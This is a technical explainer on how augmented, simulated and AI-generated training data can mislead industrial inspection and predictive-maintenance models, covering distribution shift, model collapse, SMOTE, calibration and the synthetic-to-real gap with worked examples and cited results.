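# Risks of training industrial AI on augmented, synthetic and AI-generated data

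## The data that industrial AI is trained on, and how it can mislead

Industrial AI is the use of machine learning in factories, power plants and vehicle fleets, mostly to inspect products, detect faults in machines and plan repairs. Engineers train a model on examples instead of writing rules for what, say, a crack looks like. They label each example with the correct answer, and a training program adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. This works best for things that appear often in the examples, but plant operators most want it for things that rarely happen. Developers therefore add altered copies of real images, results of physical simulations, pictures from generative models (programs that learn from examples to produce new ones like them), and labels assigned by another model. This often helps, but the added data can differ from what the plant produces. When models are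 repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models, rare cases can also disappear from the data, which researchers call model collapse.

### Three typical systems

The first is an inspection camera for the printed chassis of Philips electric shavers, described in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026). The software isolates the chassis in the picture and checks the print. A second model, which the developers trained only on 50 images of good parts, then scores how far the part departs from normal, and parts below a threshold pass. For the rest, a classifier identifies the type of defect: a fingerprint, a smudge, an interrupted print. The type matters because each one points to a different cause earlier in production, such as a misaligned printing jig or dust on a stencil. When the classifier's confidence is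 low, a person inspects the part.

A bearing monitor detects faults from vibration rather than images. Bearings carry rotating shafts on balls or rollers, and a pit in one of the rings causes a small shock each time a ball rolls over it. A sensor on the housing records the vibration many thousands of times a second, and a model uses a short stretch of this signal to determine whether the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball is faulty. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, recommend a separate yes-or-no answer for each fault, since two can occur together.

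Other models estimate how long a machine will last. Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026), in *SurvCF(t)*, define remaining useful life as m(t) = E[T − t | T > t]: the expected time left until the failure at T, given that the machine is still running at time t. Errors in the two directions are not equally bad, because an overestimate means that the machine breaks before anyone services it. The usual NASA score, which Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026), in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, set out, takes d as predicted life minus true life and adds a penalty of e^(d/10) − 1 when d is zero or positive and e^(−d/13) − 1 when it is negative. An overestimate of 20 operating cycles thus costs 6.4 and an underestimate of 20 costs 3.7. (Their formula is right, but their text attaches the word "late" to the negative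 side, which is the wrong way round.)

### Why real failures are hard to collect

A production line that works well makes few defects, and a well-built machine seldom breaks. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) presents the truck maker Scania's records of one anonymous engine component. Workshops had repaired the component in 2,272 of the 23,550 trucks in the training portion, or 9.6%, though this share is only indicative because Scania altered the repair rates before release. A model that predicted "no repair" for all of these trucks would be right about 90% of the time, but its recall, the share of real faults that a model detects, would be zero.

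Most of the penalty for wrong predictions comes from those few trucks. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) reproduces the penalties from a public challenge on the Scania data, where models had to place each component in one of five classes of wear. The penalty is 200 to 500 units for rating a component as healthier than it is, and 7 to 10 for rating it as more worn.

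For the 21,278 trucks without a repair, recording stopped before the component failed, so statisticians call their records censored. If a truck was still running at step 300, its record shows only that the component lasts longer than 300 steps. Entering it as a failure at step 300 makes the model underestimate how long components last, while discarding it leaves a sample in which early failures are too common. Karazian and colleagues use survival analysis, which is designed for censored records, but the number of observed failures stays small whatever the method.

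New products and line changeovers often leave developers with only a handful of labelled images before inspection has to start, according to *Rough Path Signature-Guided Geometry Augmentation for Few-Shot Industrial Surface Defect Detection* (2026). Kühn, Pommeranz and colleagues (2026) point out in *SynSur* that outlining defects takes expert knowledge. Companies that do have failure records tend to keep them private because they show how often their products fail.

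It is also too dangerous to run a turbine to destruction in a working plant just to record its vibration. The World Economic Forum's *Synthetic Data* (2025) gives robots and self-driving vehicles as cases where developers simulate near-misses and failures that they could not safely stage. Bearing researchers do the damage in a laboratory. The Paderborn collection, a common benchmark that *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) describes, covers 32 bearings: 6 healthy, 12 that researchers damaged on purpose, and 14 that wore out in accelerated tests. In *Multi-mode Fault Diagnosis Datasets of Three-phase Asynchronous Motor Under Variable Working Conditions*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their bearing faults sit at a single point and come in fixed degrees of severity, while wear in service is gradual, and that their laboratory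 had little of the electrical interference of a plant. Even accurate laboratory measurements can therefore misrepresent the faults that occur in a working plant.

### What developers add

From here on, "real data" means measurements or images from the actual process, with labels checked by people or by physical inspection.

Augmented data are real examples that a developer has transformed, recombined or resampled. The simplest case is rotating a photograph of a scratched panel. Kühn and colleagues study pits in ball screws, the threaded spindles that move machine tools. They take the outlines of real pits, rescale them by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and shift them by up to 50 pixels. This gives them 1,000 outlines to place on clean metal.

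Simulated data come from a physical or graphical model of the process. The standard example in research on remaining life is C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of turbofan engines that wear until they fail, under one or six operating conditions and with one or two kinds of fault. It provides complete histories up to the moment of failure, which the truck records mostly lack, but its data may be too clean. Hakyemez and Gökhan tuned the same five types of model on C-MAPSS and on records of real hard disks. The models explained about 89% of the variation in remaining life on the engines, while the best model explained about 34% on the disks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of simulation, because engines and disks are different machines, but it is a reason not to treat a C-MAPSS score as a prediction of performance on real equipment.

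Generated data are samples from a learned generative model. For the shavers, Sapoutzoglou and colleagues started from 50 real images of defects. They adapted a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, to each of three defect types. They then produced 500 images of each type, which gave 30 generated images for every real one. Simulated and generated data together make up synthetic data. The World Economic Forum divides synthetic data in much the same way and adds that the line between the two kinds is blurring.

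A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns and that developers then use for training. In the ball-screw work, a generative model adds a pit to an image of clean metal, a second model called SAM 3 traces the pit's edge, and the defect detector is trained on that trace as its label. Real images can have pseudo-labels too, for example when a plant runs its current inspection model over a year of unlabelled photographs and trains the next model on the labels it produces.

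Nobody seems to have published a count of the plants that train AI on augmented, synthetic or AI-generated data. Metrology News reported a survey of 2,263 managers and directors at manufacturers with at least 1,000 employees, in which 47% said that they use AI in quality processes, up from 33% in 2025. That figure covers all users of AI, whether or not they use synthetic data. A review, *Synthetic data generation in manufacturing* (2026), lists applications from defect detection and predictive maintenance to material design, but the list does not show how common they are. Hakyemez and Gökhan write that only about 24% of the data in recent literature on remaining life are true operating data. They cite a 2017 case study of aircraft fault messages for this, so the number deserves little weight. The other evidence comes from single companies. For example, a Philips employee is a co-author of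 the shaver study, though that system is still a work in progress.

### When the training data and the plant differ

Suppose a plant produces pairs of an input x (an image) and a correct label y with probability P(x, y). Vieira and colleagues describe the standard aim of training, which is to find a model f with a low true risk, R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], where L is the penalty for a wrong answer and the average is over P. Nobody knows P, so the training program instead minimises the average penalty over N recorded examples. This is sound if the examples are independent draws from P. If they come from some other distribution Q, the program finds a model that suits Q. Adding more examples from Q does not fix this, because they only make the model fit Q better.

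This kind of difference between training and use is called a distribution shift. When the training data are synthetic, the shift and the resulting loss of performance are called the synthetic-to-real gap. The gap can be large. In the ball-screw study, one detector scored 0.652 (out of 1) after training on real images and 0.393 after training on synthetic images alone.

The three basic forms of shift follow from the two ways of factoring the joint probability: P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

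In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. This can happen when someone fits a brighter lamp above the inspection camera, or when a new supplier delivers glossier plastic. The same marks still count as scratches, but the images now fall in a region where the model had few or no training examples.

Label shift means that the class frequencies P(y) change while each class looks the same as before. Developers often train on equal numbers of defective and good parts, but the production line then delivers one defect per thousand parts. Suppose a camera catches 95% of defects and wrongly flags 2% of good parts. On a balanced test set, 98% of its alarms are genuine, but on the line fewer than 5% are, because there are so many good parts that the false alarms far outnumber the real defects.

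In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input needs a different label. For example, when a customer tightens the specification, a 0.3 mm scratch that passed last year can become a reject. This change does not show up in the images, and someone has to revise the labels.

A generated training set can mislead in three ways at once. Its backgrounds may be too clean, its class frequencies are chosen by the developer, and its labels record what the developer asked the generator for, which is not always what an inspector would see in the image. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues suspect a problem similar to the last one. When they went from 100 to 500 mostly generated images per class, one of their two classifiers' predictions became less confident about which of three defects an image showed, possibly because borderline images overlapped between classes. This explanation is plausible but not established,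 because the other classifier's predictions became more confident and the test set held only 24 real images.

### One bad run, or errors that pass down

All the problems described so far can arise in a single round of training. If the shaver generator makes smudges too dark, the classifier will miss pale ones. This fault is serious, but it stays the same until someone changes the data, and engineers can find it by testing on real smudges.

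If, however, next year's generator is trained on this year's generated images, it learns the dark smudges as if they were real and adds errors of its own. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call this a self-consuming loop. Each round, in which a model is trained and produces data that help to train its successor, is a generation. Over the generations, common patterns become more common and the tail, the part of the distribution made up of rare cases, gets thinner. In an inspection system, the tail contains most of the interesting defects. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the result of the loop as a drift away from the true distribution that progresses with each round of training.

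A synthetic training set can misrepresent real data without leading to model collapse. However many models train on C-MAPSS, their predictions never flow back into the simulator, so its errors do not grow. The same is true of a generator that only feeds one detector. *Industrial Surface Defect Detection via Diffusion Generation and Asymmetric Student-Teacher Network* (2026) calls its method a closed loop but describes a one-way flow from defect generation to detection. Its generator learned only from images of normal surfaces, so there is good reason to question whether the generated defects resemble real ones, but no reason yet to fear collapse. The shaver team plans an actual loop, in which unfamiliar parts trigger new generation and retraining. This would add new real data at every round if the generator learns from photographs of those parts, but not if it learns from its own earlier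 images.

Several other failures have names or symptoms similar to those of model collapse. In mode collapse, a generator produces only a few kinds of output, such as 500 nearly identical scratches. This can happen even in a first model trained only on real data. An overfitted model has learned incidental details of its training examples, such as the hum of one test bench, and does badly on new examples even from the same distribution. In catastrophic forgetting, a model trained on one task after another loses what it learned earlier, so a camera that has just learned a new product no longer recognises defects on the old one. In data poisoning, an adversary plants harmful examples in the training data, whereas model collapse can happen when a team reuses its own model's output in good faith.

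## Transforming and rebalancing real data

Augmented data can be mislabeled, although they look safer than simulated or generated data because they start as real examples. A developer who transforms an example and keeps its label assumes that the label is still correct. If f*(x) is the correct label of an example x and T is the transformation, the assumption is that f*(T(x)) = f*(x). Engineers call a transformation that satisfies this condition label-preserving. Rotating a photograph of a scratched panel by ten degrees nearly always preserves the label, but several common transformations do not, or do so for only some classes.

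### When the label no longer fits

The geometry of a bearing and the speed of its shaft determine how often a ball rolls over a pit in one of the rings. Suppose this happens 100 times a second (100 Hz). If a developer stretches the recording by 5%, the frequency of the shocks falls to about 95 Hz. A slower shaft would also reduce this frequency, but it would barely change the frequencies at which the housing rings after each shock. Stretching lowers both. If the model also receives the shaft speed from a separate sensor, the shock frequency will no longer match that speed. Pits in the inner and outer rings produce shocks at different frequencies, so a large enough stretch can make one fault look like the other.

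Researchers do make larger changes. *FaultFormer* (2023), a bearing classifier, augments its data by taking half of a signal and interpolating it to full length. This halves every frequency, so the 100 Hz fault appears at 50 Hz. *Unsupervised Multi-Attention Meta Transformer for Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2025) stretches or compresses segments of a signal and asserts that this does not alter the "fault semantics". That may be true for a model that only separates healthy bearings from faulty ones, but it is doubtful for one that tells faults apart by frequency. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Rotating Machinery Intelligent Diagnosis* (2020), a benchmark study, says it is difficult to determine whether augmented fault signals still have the right label.

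A cautious alternative is to leave the signal alone and cut it into overlapping windows, as in *A Multi-size Kernel based Adaptive Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2022). A recording of 491,520 points yields 1,000 windows of 4,096 points if each starts 487 points after the last. The labels are safe, but the windows add little information: neighbours share 88% of their points, and the recording has room for only 120 windows that do not overlap. (Developers have to split the recording into training and test parts before they cut it.)

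In images, cropping is the usual way that augmentation makes a label wrong. A random crop that keeps 8% of a panel's area will usually miss a small scratch, but the file keeps the label "scratch", so the classifier learns that clean metal is defective. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) tested six trained networks on ever smaller crops of everyday photographs. The networks still recognised some classes from 8% of the image, but their accuracy on others began to fall at around 50%. A crop setting that is safe for one class can therefore produce wrong labels for another.

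### Better on average, worse for some classes

Balestriero and colleagues then measured the effect of this cropping by training a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They varied the smallest permitted crop from 100% of the image down to 8% and averaged 20 training runs at each setting. Stronger cropping raised the average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns. The damage also carried over to a new task. When they froze the network and trained only a final layer to recognise 10,000 species, accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30%. This matters for inspection because developers often start from a network someone else has pretrained.

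The effect was less common in newer designs. For 2.6% of classes in ResNet-50, 0.7% in a vision transformer and none in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a statistical test at 99% confidence rejected the hypothesis that cropping had raised accuracy. Mislabelled crops cannot be the whole cause, because weight decay, which penalises large model parameters and does not change the images, also helped some classes and hurt others.

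Part of the harm was an artefact of ImageNet's labels. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) rescored the predictions with corrected labels that allow several right answers per photograph. For the 50 classes that had suffered most, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 points to 1. By the corrected labels, the model with the strongest cropping was the best on barn spiders. But 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, which they trace to overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the model learns to call wheels cars and its accuracy on the wheel class drops.

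This explains why exempting the harmed classes from cropping, an obvious remedy, failed when Balestriero and colleagues tried it. In the wheel example, cars would still be cropped as before. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for the 50 classes that had attracted the most extra false positives. Average accuracy on the harmed classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Exempting the harmed classes had lowered their accuracy to 43.0%. With milder cropping for every class, it was 59.1%, so the targeted reduction recovered a little under half of the loss. However, milder cropping for every class also lowered overall accuracy by two points.

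*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to methods that combine two images into one, and *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that reduces the gap between classes on five datasets. The main experiments use photographs of everyday objects and animals, so the size of the effect on surface defects is unknown. It could also be a problem there, because a corner of a fingerprint on a shaver chassis could easily look like a smudge. Rare classes may be more vulnerable. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer training images than the rest, 21% were among the most affected.

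### Oversampling and SMOTE

Other methods change how often the rare class appears. Random oversampling duplicates rare examples, and random undersampling discards common ones. SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique of 2002, creates new rare examples by interpolation. It takes a rare example x_i, picks one of its five nearest rare neighbours x_j at random, and places a new point somewhere on the line between them:

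x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE) only recombines real examples, so its results are augmented data, despite the word "synthetic" in its name. More than 34,000 works cite the method, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026).

Interpolated points can be physically impossible. Suppose a motor fault occurred once at 100 rad/s, 10 Nm and 1,000 W, and once at 200 rad/s, 5 Nm and 1,000 W. The midpoint is 150 rad/s, 7.5 Nm and 1,000 W. But power is speed times torque, which is 1,125 W here, so no motor could produce this record. Interpolating on/off settings causes the same problem, because a two-position valve has no state midway between open and closed. If a single "faulty" class contains two very different faults, points between them may also fall among the data from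 healthy machines. *An Oversampling Method of Unbalanced Data for Mechanical Fault Diagnosis* warns that existing methods may fail when there are more types of fault or several faults at the same time.

SMOTE cannot push a single measurement past its limit, because any value between two permitted values is also permitted. *Close to Reality* (da Silva, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2026) counted new points that broke the rules of each dataset, largely by comparing values with their valid ranges. Consistent with this, plain SMOTE produced a negligible number, but one variant, SMOTE-LVQ, broke the rules in up to 49.7% of its points. A low count is weak evidence of realism, since range checks would not catch the impossible motor. Classification scores do not reveal the problem either, as SMOTE-SVM, another variant that produced invalid points, was among the best performers in the same study.

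According to the theory that Intharah and colleagues review, SMOTE's points do not in general follow the distribution of the rare class, and their density goes to zero near its edge. SMOTE therefore adds many typical faults and hardly any extreme ones. The original extreme examples stay in the training set, but their share of the rare class shrinks. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) states that SMOTE preserves the complex patterns and distributions of fault scenarios, which the theory contradicts as a general claim.

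Whether SMOTE improves detection depends mostly on the model. In the largest benchmark, with 104 datasets, SMOTE raised a decision tree's ROC-AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random rare case above a random common one) from 0.812 to 0.881. Intharah and colleagues found no significant difference with stronger models (random forests and gradient boosting). Tuning the alarm threshold, without any new data, balanced the accuracies on the two classes better than SMOTE did. Of 69 papers that propose new variants, 68 rated their own method best overall, which is a good reason to give them little weight. All this evidence concerns tables of measurements, so it applies to features computed from sensor signals but not directly to images.

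### Why a predicted 90% can mean 8%

Rebalancing also changes what a predicted probability means. If 1% of parts in production are defective and the developer balances the training set to 50%, a deliberate label shift, the odds of a defect before seeing a part's image change from 1:99 to 1:1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the image are these starting odds times how much likelier the image is for a defective part than for a good one. Balancing doesn't change this second factor, so the developer can correct a prediction by dividing its odds by the starting odds in training and multiplying by those in production. For example, a prediction of 90% has odds of 9:1. Dividing by 1 and multiplying by 1/99 gives 1:11, a probability of 1/12, or about 8%.

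Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the same correction for a predicted probability p as

p_corr = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·s),

where r is the true share of defects divided by the share in training, and s is the same ratio for good parts. Here r = 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and s = 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

The correction does not change the order in which the model ranks parts, but it affects where to set the alarm threshold. A threshold of 50% on the balanced model corresponds to a true defect probability of 1%, so it rejects every part with an above-average probability of being defective. If a missed defect costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest rule is to reject parts whose true defect probability is above 1/21, or 4.8%, which is about 83% on the balanced model's scale.

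Several studies have measured how much rebalancing distorts a model's predicted probabilities. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) retrained medical risk models on ten datasets with 605,842 patients. Two forms of random resampling and SMOTE all made the predicted risks less accurate, and none systematically improved the ranking of patients. The data are clinical, but the same arithmetic applies when rebalanced models predict machine faults. In industry the problem could easily go unnoticed. Intharah and colleagues audited 71 experimental studies of rebalancing, and none reported a measure of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

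Liu compared methods on five public datasets with two kinds of tree-based model. The average calibration error was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. On a dataset with only 34 positive cases, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames the tiny training set of about 50 records, because training on another balanced sample of that size gave equally bad results. But that sample had the same artificial prevalence, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Prevalence alone could account for an error of this size, because a model that always predicted 50% would be off by 0.49 on these data.

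The formula works only if rebalancing leaves the appearance of each class unchanged and the model's probabilities are right for the balanced data. SMOTE violates the first condition. When Liu applied the formula after SMOTE, the error rose from 0.090 to 0.096, whereas recalibrating the outputs on held-out real data reduced it to 0.026. Liu considers one such recalibration sufficient, but Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration did not fully repair the damage. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) show in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that Platt's scaling, a popular method that fits an S-shaped curve to the outputs, can fail after undersampling. The held-out data also need enough defects, and at 1% prevalence 1,000 parts contain only about ten.

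A plant can tolerate distorted probabilities if it sets its threshold on real parts and uses only the resulting yes or no. They are a problem on the shaver line, where the model's confidence determines which parts a person sees.

### Augmentation that copies real variation

Augmentation can still teach a bearing monitor to ignore differences that shouldn't affect its result, such as when the recording starts and which sensor makes it. *UniFault* (2025), a bearing model intended for many machines, shifts each signal in time, scales its amplitude and adds noise to imitate differences in phase, sensor gain and surroundings. The shift preserves the spacing of the shocks, except where the end of the signal is joined to its beginning. Scaling suits a model that identifies the type of fault, but it could harm one that grades severity, because a larger pit tends to cause stronger shocks.

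Some studies have also measured gains from augmentation. *Ensemble Augmentation for Deep Neural Networks Using 1-D Time Series Vibration Data* (2021) tested a noise-based method on ten bearing conditions under three loads, and its three classifiers did much better than without augmentation. With other augmentation methods it compared, adding more altered samples could lower performance. Outside industry, *ForAug* (2025), which composes training images in a controlled way, improved ImageNet accuracy by up to 6.0 points. This is an average across classes, so accuracy may still have fallen in some of them.

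A transformation is justified when an engineer can name the physical cause of the variation and its range in the plant, and changes the label or other inputs where needed. Even time stretching is more defensible if the developer adjusts the recorded shaft speed by the same factor and stays within the machine's operating speeds. A crop is fine if it keeps the defect in the frame or if someone relabels it as clean. Kirichenko and colleagues also recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing false positives and missed cases for each class. For an inspection camera, that means checking recall for each type of defect on real parts.

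## Simulated and generated images for visual inspection

Augmentation can rotate or relight a photographed scratch, but it cannot supply kinds of scratches that are missing from the collection, so developers render or generate images of those. These images always differ somewhat from the ones the production line's camera takes, and the differences arise at several stages of building the training set.

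### From real pits to a training set

The ball-screw study by Kühn and colleagues documents each step. They started with 1,035 photographs of spindles, 325 of which show a total of 357 pits, and cut 221 close-ups of pits from the training portion. The photographs already differ from production images, since they were taken in a laboratory and most of the pits appear in the upper left, probably because of the camera setup.

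Kühn and colleagues then adapted a general-purpose diffusion model to the close-ups. Without this step, the model generated detailed damage that looked nothing like the real pits. They trained a small set of additional weights on 100 close-ups and wrote a text prompt from keywords that another model had assigned to the pictures. The prompt always includes "low contrast, dim diffuse lighting" and "horizontal striations". Images from a production line with brighter lamps or a different surface finish would have lighting and textures that the prompt does not describe.

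To insert a pit, the program places the outline of a real pit on a clean photograph, crops the photograph around it, enlarges the crop to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and has the diffusion model fill in the outline. The shape is realistic as long as the model fills the whole outline and the outline lies on a plausible part of the surface. When the outline crossed the edge of a component, the model distorted the component itself. Enlarging the crop and shrinking it again usually alters the camera's sensor noise too.

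The team kept the 420 of 1,000 candidate images that scored best on similarity to real pits and to the prompt. Such selection removes many bad images, but here it also changed the mix of pit sizes. Real pits are mostly small, whereas those in the selected images were spread more evenly from small to large.

Annotation is the last step before detector training. The program derives a box from SAM 3's trace of each generated pit and softens the edge of the trace to blend the pit into the clean photograph. SAM 3 failed on a second dataset of scratches on phone screens, where its traces were often displaced or much larger than the scratch. Kühn and colleagues instead labelled the scratches with the original fill-in outline, which tends to be too large because the scratch may occupy only part of it. The complete ball-screw set took about eight hours on one graphics processor, with no manual labelling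 beyond the real pits.

Rendering avoids the annotation problem because the program that draws a scratch can record which pixels the scratch covers. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann, 2026) describes ScratchSim, which combines a design file of the part with computer-drawn scratches, a model of the material and random surroundings. But a renderer reproduces only the variation that someone has modelled. *SYNOSIS*, a rendering pipeline for metal surfaces, therefore uses textures matched to measurements of real surfaces and lets defect sizes and shapes go beyond the observed range. In *Synthetic Training Data in AI-Driven Quality Inspection*, Schraml and Notni (2024) varied camera position, lighting and computational noise in renderings of injection-moulded parts, because hardly anyone had studied how these settings affect the trained model.

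### Learning the generator instead of the defect

If every image of a defective part in a training set comes from a generator and every image of a good part comes straight from the camera, any trace the generator leaves separates the two classes perfectly. The classifier can label every training image correctly by detecting that trace, and it will do equally well on a test set made the same way. On the production line, no image carries the trace, so the classifier passes defective parts as good.

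One such trace is the seam around an inserted defect. *A Survey on Industrial Anomaly Synthesis* (2025) lists blending artefacts and inconsistent boundaries as weaknesses of methods that blend foreign textures into defect-free images. Güğül, Levi and Acar (2026), in *Accelerating New Product Introduction for Visual Quality Inspection*, found visible seams and colour shifts in their generated scratches when they left out the final step that matches colours and brightness gradients.

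The best measurements of how strongly a model can rely on a seam come from deepfake detection. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) reports a test on real photographs in which the brightness inside the face area was changed by 10%, leaving a sharp edge. One detector separated these pictures from untouched ones almost perfectly, although they contained nothing generated. When the edge was blurred, the detector needed a 60% change in brightness to do as well. The result shows how easily a model can learn to detect seams, though this is less of a fault in a deepfake detector, which is meant to find manipulation, than it would be in a defect detector.

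Other traces cover the whole picture. Many diffusion models compress an image, edit the compressed version and expand it again, which weakens fine grain even where nothing was edited. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) restored the original pixels outside the edited region, and the accuracy of two commercial detectors fell from over 90% to about 55%.

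Hand-written defect models can leave traces as well. *Synthetic data generation framework for quality control automation in rotogravure printing* (Coulibaly, Hamlich and colleagues, 2026) simulates "fisheyes", small spots where the ink did not take. It replaces the print with the background colour within about 70% of the spot's radius and multiplies the brightness by 0.85 from there to the edge. Real fisheyes will not all have these proportions, so a detector that learned these proportions would miss some.

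Kühn and colleagues reduce the risk by blending only the traced pit into a photograph, leaving the rest of the image as the camera recorded it. A developer can also have the generator redraw a patch of clean metal in some good images, blend it in and label the results "good". The generator's trace then appears in both classes and no longer predicts the label. The same images can be used to test a detector, because one that raises an alarm on redrawn clean metal is reacting to the generator.

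Including real defects in the training set also helps, because a model that relies on the trace gets them wrong. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* that this may be why a few real images often improve a detector so much. They leave the question open, because real images also correct errors in how the simulation models the sensor and the scene.

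### When more synthetic data make the result worse

Estimating a single number, such as the average brightness θ of scratches on a product, is simpler than training a detector and illustrates what developers gain and lose by adding synthetic data. In this example, n real measurements scatter around θ with variance s². Another m synthetic measurements have the same variance but scatter around θ + d, because the generator makes scratches slightly too bright. The estimate gives weight w to the synthetic average and 1 − w to the real one.

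On average this estimate is off by wd, which is its bias. The real average has variance s²/n and the synthetic average has s²/m. If the measurements are independent, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the two weighted variances:

error = (wd)² + s²((1 − w)²/n + w²/m).

Let n = 25, s = 1 and d = 0.3. With real data alone (w = 0), the error is 1/25 = 0.04. If the developer pools the 25 real measurements with 1,000 synthetic ones, then w = 1,000/1,025 = 0.976. The variance falls almost to zero, but the squared bias is 0.086 and the total error is about 0.087, more than twice the error without synthetic data.

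A smaller weight does better. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w* = (s²/n) / (d² + s²/n + s²/m).

With unlimited synthetic data, s²/m vanishes, so w* = 0.04/0.13 = 0.31 and the error is about 0.028, which is 31% lower than with real data alone. With the best weighting, 100 synthetic measurements already reduce the error to 0.029. Beyond that, making the generator more realistic (reducing d) helps far more than adding images.

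The benefit shrinks as real data accumulate. With unlimited synthetic data and the best weight, the error falls by a fraction s²/(s² + nd²).

| Real measurements | Error, real only | Error, pooled with 1,000 synthetic | Error, best weight and unlimited synthetic | Reduction from best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.066 | 74% |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.028 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.075 | 0.009 | 10% |
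| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.047 | 0.0024 | 3% |

In this example, pooling without weights helps only with up to 11 real measurements. In practice nobody knows d, so developers have to try several weights and check each on held-out real images. The formula also cannot predict a detector's score, because a detector has millions of parameters and its training images differ from real ones in many ways at once.

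### Results on ball screws and phone screens

Kühn and colleagues trained three detectors on different mixtures of images and tested them on real ones. They report average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of defects the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. An alarm counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one enough. Standard AP averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, while AP50 requires only 50%. In the table, 100% means as many images as the full real training set. The three middle columns are for pits on ball screws, and the last is for scratches on phone screens, with 260 real training images and 80 test images.

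| Real / synthetic | YOLOv26, pits | LW-DETR, pits | YOLOX, pits | YOLOv26, scratches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0 | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.595 | 0.953 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0.583 | 0.936 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.641 | 0.642 | 0.568 | 0.913 |
| 25% / 75% | 0.602 | 0.611 | 0.536 | 0.872 |
| 0 / 100% | 0.393 | 0.456 | 0.294 | 0.500 |
| 100% / 100% | 0.659 | 0.661 | 0.606 | 0.908 |
| 100% / 200% | 0.646 | 0.663 | 0.588 | 0.934 |

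Every detector performs much worse when trained only on synthetic images than when trained on real ones, partly because it draws boxes slightly in the wrong place or at the wrong size. YOLOX trained on synthetic pits scores 0.730 when a 50% overlap is enough, but only 0.148 when 75% is required. When trained on real images, it scores 0.865 and 0.685. Inaccurate automatic labels or generated shapes could cause these box errors.

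Adding synthetic pits to the complete real set changed AP by +0.007, −0.005 and +0.011 for the three detectors. But doubling the data while keeping the same number of passes also doubles the amount of training, and no run trained on real images alone for that long. When Kühn and colleagues halved the number of passes to keep the amount of training equal, YOLOv26 improved from 0.652 to 0.667, while LW-DETR and YOLOX lost 0.012 and 0.006. These differences are small for a test set of about 71 pits (a fifth of the 357), where a single pit changes recall by 1.4 points.

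Sinha and colleagues plot AP50 from the same experiments against the share of real images. They conclude that synthetic images can replace about half of the labelled ones while lowering AP50 by at most 0.02, because the curves for the pits flatten once half of the images are real. In the original table, YOLOX loses slightly more, 0.024. More seriously, nobody trained a detector on half of the real images without any synthetic ones. Such a detector might have scored just as well, in which case the synthetic half contributed nothing. For the same reason, these runs do not support the claim by Kühn and colleagues that their synthetic pits help most when real data are scarce.

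On the phone screens, real images alone give an AP50 of 0.995, leaving almost no room for improvement. On the curve, the best mixture that keeps all real images loses only 0.005. By the stricter AP, that mixture loses 0.019, and its recall falls from 98.2% to 95.7%, which more than doubles the share of missed scratches. The oversized labels are a likely cause, though the experiment does not separate their effect from that of differences in appearance.

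ScratchSim includes the missing baseline. On real photographs of a glossy toy car, detectors trained only on real images performed very badly when fewer than half of those images were available. With renderings added, 10% of the real images were enough for high scores, and 50% were enough to outperform detectors trained on the full real set. Mixing the two kinds of images worked about as well as training on renderings first and real images afterwards. Training on renderings alone was clearly worse than training on real images. Results for a matte industrial grip followed the same pattern. The study covers only two objects, but it is much better evidence that synthetic defects help when real ones are scarce.

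### Four scratches from a new product

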